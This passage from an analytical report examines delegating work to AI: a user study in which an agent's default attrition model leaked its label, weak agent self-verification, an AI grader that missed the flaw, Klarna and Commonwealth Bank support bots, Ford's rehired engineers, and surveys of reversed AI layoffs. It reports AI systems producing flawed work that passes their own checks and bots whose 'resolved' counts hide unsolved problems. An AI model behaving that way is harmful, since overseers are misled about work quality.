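Ma and colleagues sorted participants into experts and novices by how they rated their own data science experience and confidence, not by a test. They split the group at the widest gap in the scores, which gave eight experts (all five data scientists, two product managers and an engineer) and 12 novices. Graders then scored each notebook for completeness (whether it contained the four things requested) and validity (whether the analysis was sound). Finally, participants answered questions about their own model, such as how the label had been made.

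| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average completeness | about 44% | about 58% |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Notebooks with a trained model | 6 | 9 |
| Notebooks with label leakage | 4 | 7 |
| People who noticed the circularity | 2 | 0 |

Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained the flaw, or 11 of the 15 that had a trained model. None of the people responsible for them noticed it. The two people who noticed were data scientists whose own notebooks avoided the flaw. Two novices also trained models without it, apparently by luck, since no novice showed awareness of the problem.

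We can't infer from the 11 flawed notebooks how often AI analyses are wrong in general. Ma and colleagues chose the task because the agent made the error by default, and a newer model might avoid it or warn the user. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the agent made leakage more likely. However, *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in machine-learning code written by other agents, so the problem isn't confined to this task or agent.

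The domain experts' finished work was little better than the novices'. Four of the six experts who trained a model produced a flawed one, compared with seven of the nine novices. The nine-point difference in average validity is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. An organisation that assumed the result was sound because an expert was in charge of the agent would usually have been wrong.

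Expertise made a larger difference to understanding, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the least involved, a data scientist, passed the work to three subagents, ignored their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result. No novice scored above 60%. Three experts and five novices couldn't say whether the data included a label showing who had left, although the brief had told them.

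### The price of understanding

Participants who understood their work better tended to complete less of it. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of the notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding Ma and colleagues could score. A data scientist with a perfect understanding score completed an eighth of the notebook, while two designers finished everything and scored zero on understanding. One of the designers sent only two prompts, pasting in the brief and then asking whether the prototype met the requirements.

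A product manager who judged the notebooks by completeness would have ranked the two designers well above the data scientist, who was one of the two people who could have warned the manager about the circular label. Completeness is a tempting measure for a busy manager because it takes only a glance to see whether a notebook has a model, some charts and a discussion of next steps.

The 30-minute limit explains some of this trade-off. Ma and colleagues designed the assignment so that neither a person nor a model could do it adequately in that time. A careful expert might well have finished in an afternoon, but a novice might need much longer. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions, built nothing, and afterwards couldn't recall the specifics of what it had explained.

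Participants also chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been the people who would have understood least anyway. Randomised experiments help with this problem, but their results conflict. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers wrote code with an unfamiliar library. Those assigned an AI assistant scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards than those without one, and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find an AI's mistakes.

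But using AI doesn't have to reduce understanding. In a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares the two studies, notes that the gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. Developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations also did better than those who let the AI write everything. Participants in both experiments chose how to use the assistant, so neither proves that asking for explanations caused the better scores.

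An organisation may not need its staff to understand some of the work they do with AI. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which 487 consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data science tasks outside their normal skills. Without AI, they scored 63 percentage points below professional data scientists on coding and 32 on statistics. With ChatGPT and some training, the gaps shrank to 14 and 12 points. The consultants with ChatGPT learned nothing measurable about data science, but their employer would have got much better work from them.

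The same consultants remained well behind on the task most like the attrition model, which was to build a model that predicted football results and judge how far to rely on it. Their gains in coding were therefore a poor guide to the quality of their predictive models.

### Checks that missed the flaw

Several novices tried to check the work. One engineer had agents critique each other, and the designer who sent two prompts used the second to ask for a check against the brief. Both notebooks scored 100% for completeness, and both contained the flaw. The designer's request was reasonable, but it could only reveal missing parts, so it could not show that the model was circular.

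Asking an agent to look for mistakes also has limits. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on computing tasks and found that they almost always checked their own work. When a check flagged an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong answers passed the checks, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly identified. Such an agent's warnings are therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the work is right.

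Careful reading didn't help much either. Another designer, who could not "really pick out issues" but kept reading, ended with a validity score of 38%. In a second part of the study, Ma and colleagues gave all 20 participants a flawed plan and a flawed notebook from a different analysis, of which employees were adopting an AI tool, and asked them to find the problems without AI. Experts also struggled with errors that reading alone doesn't expose.

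Fourteen participants spotted that the analysis had excluded employees who never used the tool, which was stated in the text. Nobody reported that the correlations were practically zero, at about −0.005, and that the write-up omitted this. The number was in the output, but a reader had to compare it with the interpretation below to see the problem. Nobody noticed that the text described a cleaning step the code didn't perform. Participants had only 30 minutes for the two exercises, so a longer review might have found more. Even so, a reviewer's approval may be weak evidence for claims the reviewer hasn't checked against the underlying numbers.

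### What a confident answer tells a superior

Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data work and how comfortable they were delegating it. These ratings strongly predicted how confident they felt in the output afterwards, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Trust also predicted how satisfied and successful people felt, but not how complete or valid their notebooks were.

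When someone tells a superior "I'm confident in this analysis", that confidence may largely reflect an attitude they held before the analysis existed. The study supports this reading but doesn't settle it. People who trusted AI more also tended to rate their own expertise higher (a correlation of about 0.5), so some of their confidence may have come from knowing the subject. And because only 17 notebooks were scored for validity, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality.

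Other studies measure confidence against accuracy more directly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for reviewing an AI agent's work. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that on one problem, 80% of participants were confident they could prove a solution correct, but only 47.8% got it right.

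Asking staff how closely they supervise the AI may not help either. Ma and colleagues compared how involved people said they usually were in AI work with how involved they were during the session. Seven of the 12 novices overstated their involvement and none understated it, while some experts overstated theirs and others understated it. Some novices may have described their usual work accurately but delegated more in the session because the task was unfamiliar. That would still matter to a superior, because close supervision is hardest on unfamiliar tasks.

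The designer who kept reading trusted AI less than any other participant did and rated their confidence in the output at one out of five, but used the agent anyway. They explained, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The resulting notebook was 63% complete, and a superior who saw only the file would not have known about the designer's doubts.

### An AI grader that missed it too

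Ma and colleagues used another AI model to suggest scores for the notebooks, and two data science experts checked the scores. The experts changed 15 of the 160, so by their judgement the model was right more than 90% of the time. But most of the changes were to scores for the item on circularity, where the model sometimes missed the leakage even though its instructions described the flaw. That item had only 20 scores, and the model may have got as many as eight of them wrong.

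Only one expert checked each notebook, and that expert saw the aid's suggestion before settling on a score. If the suggestions swayed the experts, they could also have missed some leakage, and the true number of flawed notebooks would be higher than 11.

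## Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Ma and colleagues could have somebody read all 20 notebooks, but the executives in charge of a large customer service operation can't read two million chats a month, so they rely on counts such as chats handled, calls avoided and minutes per conversation. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, both cited such counts when they gave customer service work to AI. Both later said they had got something wrong. Neither case fits well with how news stories often describe them, as companies that sacked people, found that the bot couldn't do the work and hired the people back.

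### Klarna's first month of results

In early 2024 Klarna launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Klarna published results after a month, which FF News reproduces in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as human agents, finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. It worked around the clock in more than 35 languages. Klarna expected to gain $40 million from it.

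If these figures were even roughly right, refusing to use the assistant would have been a costly case of disuse. But some are better evidence of quality than others. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, explained the $40 million in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna expected to pay outside customer service suppliers that much less than it had budgeted for the year. This is a reasonable estimate of the saving on suppliers' bills, but it leaves out any money Klarna might later lose through poorer service, for example if customers left.

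Siemiatkowski also told CBS News that the key measure was whether the assistant made fewer and less severe mistakes than people did. That is a much better measure than the number of chats, but he gave no error rates. Even with a low average error rate, the assistant could often be wrong on one kind of question.

Klarna normally needed about 3,000 agents, according to Siemiatkowski, so the assistant took two thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the labour. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or just under 3 minutes for each of the assistant's 2.3 million chats. The other 2,300 agents would have had about 19 minutes for each remaining chat. They presumably also answered phone calls and emails, so the real gap was smaller, but the most likely explanation is still that the assistant mostly got the quick questions.

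This makes the equal satisfaction scores less impressive, because customers were probably rating the human agents on harder conversations. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 might have a similar cause. If the 11 minutes was an average over all chats before the launch, and the 2 minutes covers only chats that the assistant took, part of the improvement comes from comparing easy questions with a mix of easy and hard ones.

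### Who employed the 700 agents

The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) pointed out that Klarna had laid off roughly the same number of people in 2022. Later accounts mistook this coincidence for cause and effect. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* says Klarna laid off around 700 employees in 2022 to make way for AI. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still describes Klarna as a company that replaced its workers and had to rehire.

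Siemiatkowski gave CBS News a different account. He said that Klarna did not employ the customer service agents, who worked for large outside suppliers. He attributed the 2022 layoffs, which affected about 800 people but no customer service agents, to a change in investors' mood. The dates support him, since Klarna began working with OpenAI only in 2023.

The figure of 700 therefore describes how much less of the agents' time Klarna bought. There is no good evidence that Klarna dismissed 700 people because of the assistant. It is less clear what happened to the agents, because their employers could have moved them to other clients or let them go.

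Some of the outsourcing was recent. According to *Klarna’s Quiet Second Leg*, a blog post by Outsource Accelerator, a firm that promotes outsourcing, Klarna transferred 750 roles to two suppliers in August and October 2023. Most or all of them were in customer service, and any others were in preventing financial crime. If that is right, some of the people answering Klarna's customers had been Klarna employees a few months before the assistant arrived. The transfers would also have reduced Klarna's headcount without any use of AI, though the company credits AI for its smaller staff.

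The hiring freeze was a separate decision. It began before the assistant's global launch, in October 2023 according to Siemiatkowski or December according to The Next Web, so the results of that launch can't have prompted it. Fortune (2024) nevertheless reported in February that the assistant's apparent success seemed to have changed how Klarna hired. The freeze also applied to Klarna's employees, who did not do the assistant's kind of work. Klarna already had some experience with an AI tool that helped agents and other staff, but success in answering customers' questions would be weak evidence of how many marketers or lawyers a company needs.

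### Contacts that come back

Chats handled, calls avoided and handling time are proxies for whether customers get their problems solved. All three can improve while the service gets worse. The number of chats handled rises when customers have to come back and explain their problem again. Calls avoided can include people who gave up. A bot can shorten handling time by ending conversations too early.

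A figure such as two thirds of chats "handled" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes chats that the assistant passed to a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, had such a chat when he tested Klarna's assistant in 2024. He found that it recited the company's documentation and soon transferred him. He praised it for not making things up, but described it as basically "a filter to get to customer support".

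A hypothetical example shows how far a proxy measure can mislead. Suppose 3,000 customers contact a company each week. Staff spend 6 minutes on each of 2,100 simple questions and 10 minutes on each of 900 harder ones, which takes 210 hours and 150 hours, or 360 in total. The company then installs a bot that closes all the simple contacts and passes the rest to staff, so its weekly report shows that the bot "resolves" 70% of contacts.

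But a third of the customers with simple questions didn't get what they needed. These 700 people return later with a harder problem. For instance, someone who asked about a missing refund now also has a late fee and a reminder letter, and a member of staff needs 15 minutes to sort it out.

| | Before the bot | Manager's forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts that staff answer each week | 3,000 | 900 | 1,600 |
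| Staff hours needed | 360 | 150 | 325 |
| Average minutes per contact | 7.2 | 10 | 12.2 |

The bot has settled 1,400 of the 3,000 cases (47%) but saved 35 hours, less than a tenth of the work. A manager who cut the staff to 150 hours would have less than half the hours needed. The shortage might not show for several weeks, because the customers come back only when the next bill arrives. The staff's average handling time has risen by more than two thirds, so a manager who judges them by it may conclude that they have become slow.

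Each contact the bot closes saves the time a person would have spent on it, minus the chance that the customer returns multiplied by the length of the return visit. Here that is 6 − (1/3 × 15) = 1 minute. If return visits took 18 minutes, the bot would save nothing. At 20 minutes it would add to the staff's work, and the report would still show 70% resolved. If returning customers had to go through the bot again before reaching a person, the report would also credit the bot with another 700 chats.

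The example understates the bot's saving in one respect, because it ignores the problems that human agents leave unsolved. Suppose one in ten customers with simple questions used to return after talking to a person, and each return visit also took 15 minutes. The staff would then have needed 412.5 hours before the bot, and the saving would be 87.5 hours, or 21%. A bot's return rate is therefore hard to interpret without the equivalent rate for human agents.

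Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which is the best evidence of quality in its announcement. The figure covered only one month, so it would have missed many customers whose problem came back with a later bill. The overall drop could also hide a rise in repeat inquiries among the minority of customers with complicated problems.

### Klarna changes the mix

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported the remarks and his promise that customers would always be able to reach a person. He had told CBS News a year earlier that people should have that option, so he was apparently admitting to a failure in practice more than changing his principles.

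It is hard to establish how far quality fell. Outsource Accelerator's blog post reports a 22% drop in customer satisfaction but gives no source. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. In GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), she describes complaints about generic answers and trouble with complicated questions, though the assistant did well on simple, repetitive ones. That fits the pattern in the 2024 figures.

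At the time of Ivanova's report, the rehiring that made headlines amounted to two new freelance agents in a pilot scheme that let people choose their own hours. A Klarna spokesperson told her that the company was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first". According to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*, the assistant was still handling around two thirds of inquiries. It had handled the same share in its first month.

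Klarna may have needed more people than that. In September 2025 Business Insider reported, citing three employees, that the company had moved staff from marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, notes that nobody outside the company knows how many. Unless it was only a handful, which would mean little, a large number of transfers would suggest that Klarna had badly underestimated how much work still needed people.

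By November 2025, according to Klarna (2025), the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up 22% from 700, and had saved $60 million. Klarna reported the following February that the value of purchases made through it had risen 32% in a year, so more customers asking the same questions could explain the whole increase in the assistant's work. The saving per replaced job also rose, from about $57,000 to about $70,000, perhaps because the $60 million covers a longer period or different costs. The agent count and the total saving again measure labour and money, so they can't show whether the quality problem that Siemiatkowski had described six months earlier had gone away.

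The figure of 853 appears to be the latest Klarna has given. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports a net profit of $9 million, compared with a loss of $53 million a year earlier, and mentions productivity gains from AI without singling out the support assistant. On 17 November 2026, Klarna opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. That is a more cautious start than the 2024 launch, which reached 23 markets within a month, although companies often release new products to a few users first.

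This can be read as Klarna learning what the assistant could do. It kept the assistant for the questions it answered well, brought in some people for the rest, and says it still saves a lot of money. Nobody knew in 2024 exactly where the assistant's limits were, and a company that never delegates too much is probably being too cautious. The decision was also fairly easy to reverse, because Klarna bought agents' time from suppliers and could buy more. Rebuilding a department after dismissing everyone who knew how it worked would have been much harder.

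Klarna also shows some sign of better checking. On the November 2025 earnings call, Siemiatkowski described staff examining about 5,000 customer interactions in detail every week and conducting more than 200 customer interviews. He was discussing Klarna's product improvements in general, so this may have little to do with the support assistant, but reading conversations is a far better way to find bad answers than counting conversations.

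The case for calling this a success is fairly strong on cost but unproven on quality. Klarna's profit depends mainly on payments and lending, so it is weak evidence that customer service recovered. Some customers also got poor answers while Klarna was learning this. Klarna could probably have learned the same thing with less harm by comparing the assistant with human agents on similar questions before expanding its use.

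### Forty-five roles at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank's decision was much smaller. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot for phone calls. Most of the public information about its reasoning comes from *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, by the Finance Sector Union, the bank's opponent in the dispute. According to the union, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls.

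Union members who worked on the phones called this "an outright lie". They said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of repeatedly refusing to be open about call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the layoffs in August, before another hearing due on the 25th. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologised to the 45 employees, said it should have been more thorough, and let them keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The union says those who left would still get a payment.

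The phrase "business considerations" is vague. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. If so, the bank probably knew that calls were up but expected them to fall again. That would mean the bank made a bad forecast and did not lie, but withholding the figures gave staff reason to suspect that it had lied.

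Neither side's account includes evidence that the bot answered calls badly. Fisher writes that customers flooded the bank with unresolved issues, and that the bank acknowledged empathy can't be automated. He cites no source for either claim, and the bank's statement doesn't mention customer complaints or empathy.

A bank may still need all its staff even if its voice bot works well. Suppose staff answer 20,000 calls a week, and a new bot takes over 2,000 of them. If total calls then rise to 23,000 and the bot still takes 2,000, staff must answer 21,000, which is 5% more than before the bot. The bank could accurately report 2,000 calls avoided a week while its staff rightly complained that they had never been busier. The number of staff the bank needs depends on how many calls remain, which "calls avoided" doesn't measure.

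Cutting the 45 roles was premature substitution even if the bot did everything its makers promised, because the margin for error was also very thin. The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, according to Information Age, so the cuts were less than 2% of the total. If everyone did similar work, a 2% rise in calls would have cancelled the saving. Calls to a large bank almost certainly vary by more than that from month to month, so a brief drop after the bot's launch would have been poor evidence that 45 jobs had become unnecessary.

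### What the phone staff knew

The bank's decision-makers lacked, or ignored, information that they could have understood without knowing anything about AI. Staff who answered the phones knew that the calls kept coming and that a department offering overtime has no spare people. The bank's phone and payroll records would have contained the same information. An executive who doesn't know how to evaluate a voice bot can still ask whether the team it is meant to relieve is working extra hours.

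Managers may hesitate to rely on such reports because staff who face redundancy have a reason to say they are busy. But managers can check these claims against call records and overtime payments, which is presumably why the union pressed for the figures. In this case, a union campaign and a tribunal brought the information to the people who could act on it, several weeks after the bank had told 45 people that it didn't need them.

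Klarna's case is harder to reconstruct. The agents who took over chats that the assistant couldn't finish were well placed to see which customers came back and why. But they worked for outside companies that sold agents' time, so Klarna had reason to doubt any criticism of the assistant from those companies.

Klarna's own employees, by contrast, had a financial incentive to support AI. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski had won them over to it by promising them a share of the productivity gains in their pay. The company said that by November 2025 average pay per employee had risen from $126,000 to $232,000. There is no evidence that anyone hid a problem as a result. But an employee who raised doubts about the assistant would have been questioning a project that the chief executive had publicly praised and that was helping to fund colleagues' pay rises.

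Customers were probably the first to notice the bad answers. Some would have complained or asked for a person, and Klarna could learn from those cases. But when a customer gave up, Klarna may have counted the chat as one the assistant had handled in under two minutes.

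## Ford's quality engineers and the surveys of reversed job cuts

A flaw in a car's design can take years to come to light, much longer than a chatbot's failure to find a customer's refund. In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Over the previous three years it had brought in about 350 veteran engineers, known internally as "gray beards", who review designs, train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools that work badly (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*).

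Good evidence supports only parts of the simpler story in many headlines, in which Ford replaced its engineers with AI, the AI failed, and Ford hired them back.

### What Ford admitted

Despite its headline, The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes the 350 as a mix of rehires, new hires and promoted employees. Rogelberg adds that some came from suppliers. Neither gives a breakdown, so it is unclear how many had left Ford and returned.

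It is also unclear why the veterans had left, and Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, was vague about the reasons, according to The Next Web. Ford has shed roughly 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but some engineers may have retired, and there is no good evidence that Ford dismissed them because it expected AI to do their jobs. Poon did admit that Ford had wrongly thought adding AI to its existing design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car. That counts as premature substitution even if every veteran left by choice, because Ford relied on software to replace their experience without sound evidence that it could.

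*AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) dates the hiring to June 2026, but that is when Ford talked about it. If the hiring took three years, it began in about 2023, so the first tools that disappointed Ford were probably older than most of the AI now on sale. The case is therefore weak evidence about what today's systems can do.

Ford also kept using AI. Rogelberg describes a system that uses ordinary smartphones to photograph hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator to a bad one. It runs in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras. Neither Rogelberg nor The Next Web names the tools that disappointed Ford. But the veterans' main task is to find faults in a design before it reaches the factory, which suggests that the tools fell short there. The results are much easier to verify on the assembly line than in design. An operator can look at a hose and see whether the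 camera was right, but a bracket that will crack after four winters looks fine when it is approved.

The simpler story has spread into reference material. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the case, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures*, with an AI-written summary stating that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI. The monitor classed seven of the 11 news articles it collected on Ford as reporting an AI incident, meaning that AI had caused actual harm, and the other four as background. An official who consults the monitor before buying a quality system could get a stronger account of the failure than Ford's statements support.

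### What the quality ranking measures

The day after Ford's press call, J.D. Power, a market research firm, published its 2026 survey of new cars. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands, up from tenth a year earlier. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* credits the hiring with helping Ford reach the top for the first time since 2010.

The veterans may have helped, but the ranking isn't enough to tell. Ford also set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI, according to The Next Web. The improvement could have come from the veterans, from better AI, or from fewer faults in the cars' software. Ford's position also depends on how its rivals did. To find out what the veterans contributed, Ford could compare parts they reviewed with similar parts they didn't.

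J.D. Power counts problems that owners report in the first 90 days, and Ford had 152 per 100 vehicles. Faults that take longer to appear show up in recalls, where Ford's record is much worse. By late June it had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than double the number from the next manufacturer. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, calls recall costs a lagging measure. That is reasonable, since recalls can involve cars designed before the veterans arrived. The delay also means it is too early to know how well the cars the veterans reviewed will hold up.

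### Losing the people who can judge the work

When experienced engineers leave, a company loses their work and much of its ability to judge the work of other people and machines. Some of Ford's most experienced engineers left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. Their departure could therefore have made the tools worse and left Ford less able to check the tools' work.

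An example shows why executives might not notice. Suppose an AI system designs 100 small parts a year. Veterans catch most of the flawed designs and fix nearly all of those they catch. Then the veterans retire. New car models need different parts, nobody can tell the system what has changed, and the remaining staff catch only a quarter of the flawed designs.

| Designs per year | With the veterans | After they leave |
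|---|---|---|
| Sound when the AI produces them | 70 | 60 |
| Flawed when the AI produces them | 30 | 40 |
| Flaws that staff catch | 20 | 10 |
| Flaws that staff fix | 18 | 5 |
| Sound in the end | 88 | 65 |

An executive who counts the flaws that staff report will see them halve, from 20 to 10, and may conclude that the AI has improved. But the number of designs that still contain a flaw has nearly tripled, from 12 to 35. A carmaker eventually learns of such flaws through warranty claims and recalls, but a company that commissions market research might never discover the flaws in it. Warranty claims and recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, though nobody has shown how much of that was related to AI.

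Executives may also struggle to tell which employees they most need to keep. In *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026), Nita Chhinzer, a management researcher at the University of Guelph, says job descriptions list tasks but leave out things like spotting problems and taking initiative, which she estimates make up half of job performance. Managers also inflate performance reviews, so nearly everyone looks good on file. Executives may not be able to tell from these records which engineers remember why a bracket failed in 2009.

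The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis compares AI delegation to outsourcing in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026). He opposes neither, and thinks much of the resistance to AI agents resembles a moral panic. But he argues that a company that outsources sensibly keeps enough expertise to specify the work, integrate the result with its other work, assess its quality and replace the supplier if necessary. He gives Boeing as an example of a company that kept too little when it had suppliers around the world build large sections of the 787 airliner. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget, and Boeing found it harder to see and fix problems where they arose. Outsourcing wasn't the only cause, because Boeing was also attempting many technical innovations.

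Ford seems to have fallen short on the same points. Its written design requirements apparently left out things the veterans knew, so it could not fully specify the work to an AI system. With fewer veterans, it was less able to assess the result. Rebuilding the human alternative took three years. Spinellis adds that an AI agent is less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an absurd instruction. An experienced human supplier might have told Ford that its requirements were incomplete.

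Spinellis concludes that organisations shouldn't delegate important work to AI if nobody inside can assess its quality, but this is too strict as a general rule. The building-supplies firm, for example, already buys legal work it can't assess, relying on the solicitor's qualifications and on being able to claim compensation for negligence. It could reasonably use AI to draft contracts if it kept paying a solicitor to review the important ones. Ford couldn't have replaced its quality engineers with outside reviewers as easily, because few people beyond the company and its suppliers know how its past designs failed.

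### Four figures on reversed job cuts

Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, for the Associated Press, that it is "hard to know" how often companies regret such decisions. Several companies have still published figures, and all of them sell something to the employers they study.

SHL, which sells tests of employees' abilities, uses "AI rebounding" to mean replacing an employee with AI and then asking them to return. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes how SHL ran its survey. Robert Half, a staffing agency that earns money when companies hire, gives its figure in *The AI hiring paradox*. Careerminds, which published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), sells workforce-planning software and outplacement services, which help laid-off staff find new jobs. Gartner (2026) sells research and advice to executives.

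| Publisher | Who answered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said that AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |
| Robert Half | More than 2,000 US hiring managers | 3 in 10 employers cut positions after adopting AI, then restored them |
| Careerminds | 600 human resources staff who had made layoffs in the past year | After AI-led layoffs, 33% had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 36% more than half |
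| Gartner | Nobody, as this is a forecast | 30% of employees replaced by AI will return to work for their employers by 2029 |

SHL's US figure can't be true of the whole workforce. The US has about 160 million workers, so 19% would be about 30 million people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 121,401 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, and 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Hong. Employers don't announce every cut, but if both numbers were right, they would have announced less than 1% of their AI job cuts. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or clicked through the online form carelessly. The figure also counts everyone whose employer invited them back, and some of them may have refused.

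SHL's figure is a share of all the employed people it surveyed, most of whom had presumably never lost a job to AI. The headline on Hong's article misreports it as a share of workers replaced by AI, stating that nearly 20% of such workers in the US are being asked back.

Robert Half's number has a similar problem. Its own article says that 3 in 10 employers cut positions and later restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers. Hong reports a Robert Half figure of 32%, but as a share of hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI. *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, in Canadian HR Reporter, describes a 2025 Orgvue survey in which 39% of business leaders had made such cuts. If that rate held for 1,000 employers, 390 would have cut jobs. The number that later reversed at least some of the cuts would be 300 (77% of the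 390) under the first reading and about 125 under the second.

Employers sometimes restore jobs for reasons other than AI failure. Among the managers who had restored positions, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited increased business demand. Commonwealth Bank likewise needed its phone staff when calls increased.

### Regret in the headlines and in the answers

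The Careerminds survey gives the most detail, and its results are less negative than its headings suggest. According to one heading, 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies cost more than they saved, but the text below it gives the figure as 31%. Another 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead, so the heading seems to include the organisations that broke even.

The survey's finding on regret has also been overstated. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported it under the headline *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs*. Only 8% of respondents would repeat the process unchanged, but half would make only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut, and 41% would definitely approach the cuts differently. The headline counts both groups as regretting the layoffs, so it includes even a manager who would cut 45 jobs instead of 50.

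When asked how the replacement had gone, 21% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and 66% said it had successfully replaced some of them. Only 12% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. The respondents had carried out the layoffs, so they had some reason to defend them, but this did not stop them from saying they would do things differently.

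When Careerminds asked what would have helped, 54% said that a clearer understanding of AI's capabilities would have led to better decisions, and 41% wanted more data on their employees' skills. Careerminds sells software that provides both kinds of information, so it had a motive to ask. Even so, these managers were admitting that they had cut jobs without knowing enough about the tool or the people it replaced.

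Gartner's 30% forecast applies only if organisations don't overhaul how they plan their workforce, according to its press release. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) describes the five-step planning method that Gartner introduced with the forecast. The forecast also implies that 70% of the people AI replaces won't be back by 2029, though few headlines mentioned this.

### Why the figures can't be added up

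These figures measure different things. SHL counts workers, Robert Half counts employers, Careerminds groups employers by the share of roles they refilled, and Gartner forecasts a share of displaced employees. A company that cuts 1,000 jobs and refills ten could count as one reversal in a survey of employers, even though it refilled only 1% of the jobs.

The survey results also depend on why people believe a layoff happened. An employer with falling sales may prefer to blame AI because that sounds more forward-looking, and the workers it dismisses know only what it told them. If the real cause was falling sales, refilling the jobs when sales recover is not evidence about AI.

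Some restored jobs go to different people from those who lost them. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Gartner expects companies to pay more when they rehire, while Forrester, another research firm, expects employers to quietly reverse half of AI layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages. Both could be right about different jobs. Suppose a company replaces 100 support staff in Ohio with a chatbot, finds that the chatbot can't handle the work, and hires 100 people in Manila at a third of the pay. A survey of employers may record 100 restored roles, while a survey of the Ohio workers would record none. The company underestimated how much work still needed people, yet it may be better off than before it bought the chatbot.

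### Jobs that have stayed cut

Headcount data avoid some of these problems because they record how many people have jobs, not why. In October 2026, Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It compared each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Only the latest eight of these 70 comparisons showed a fall, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

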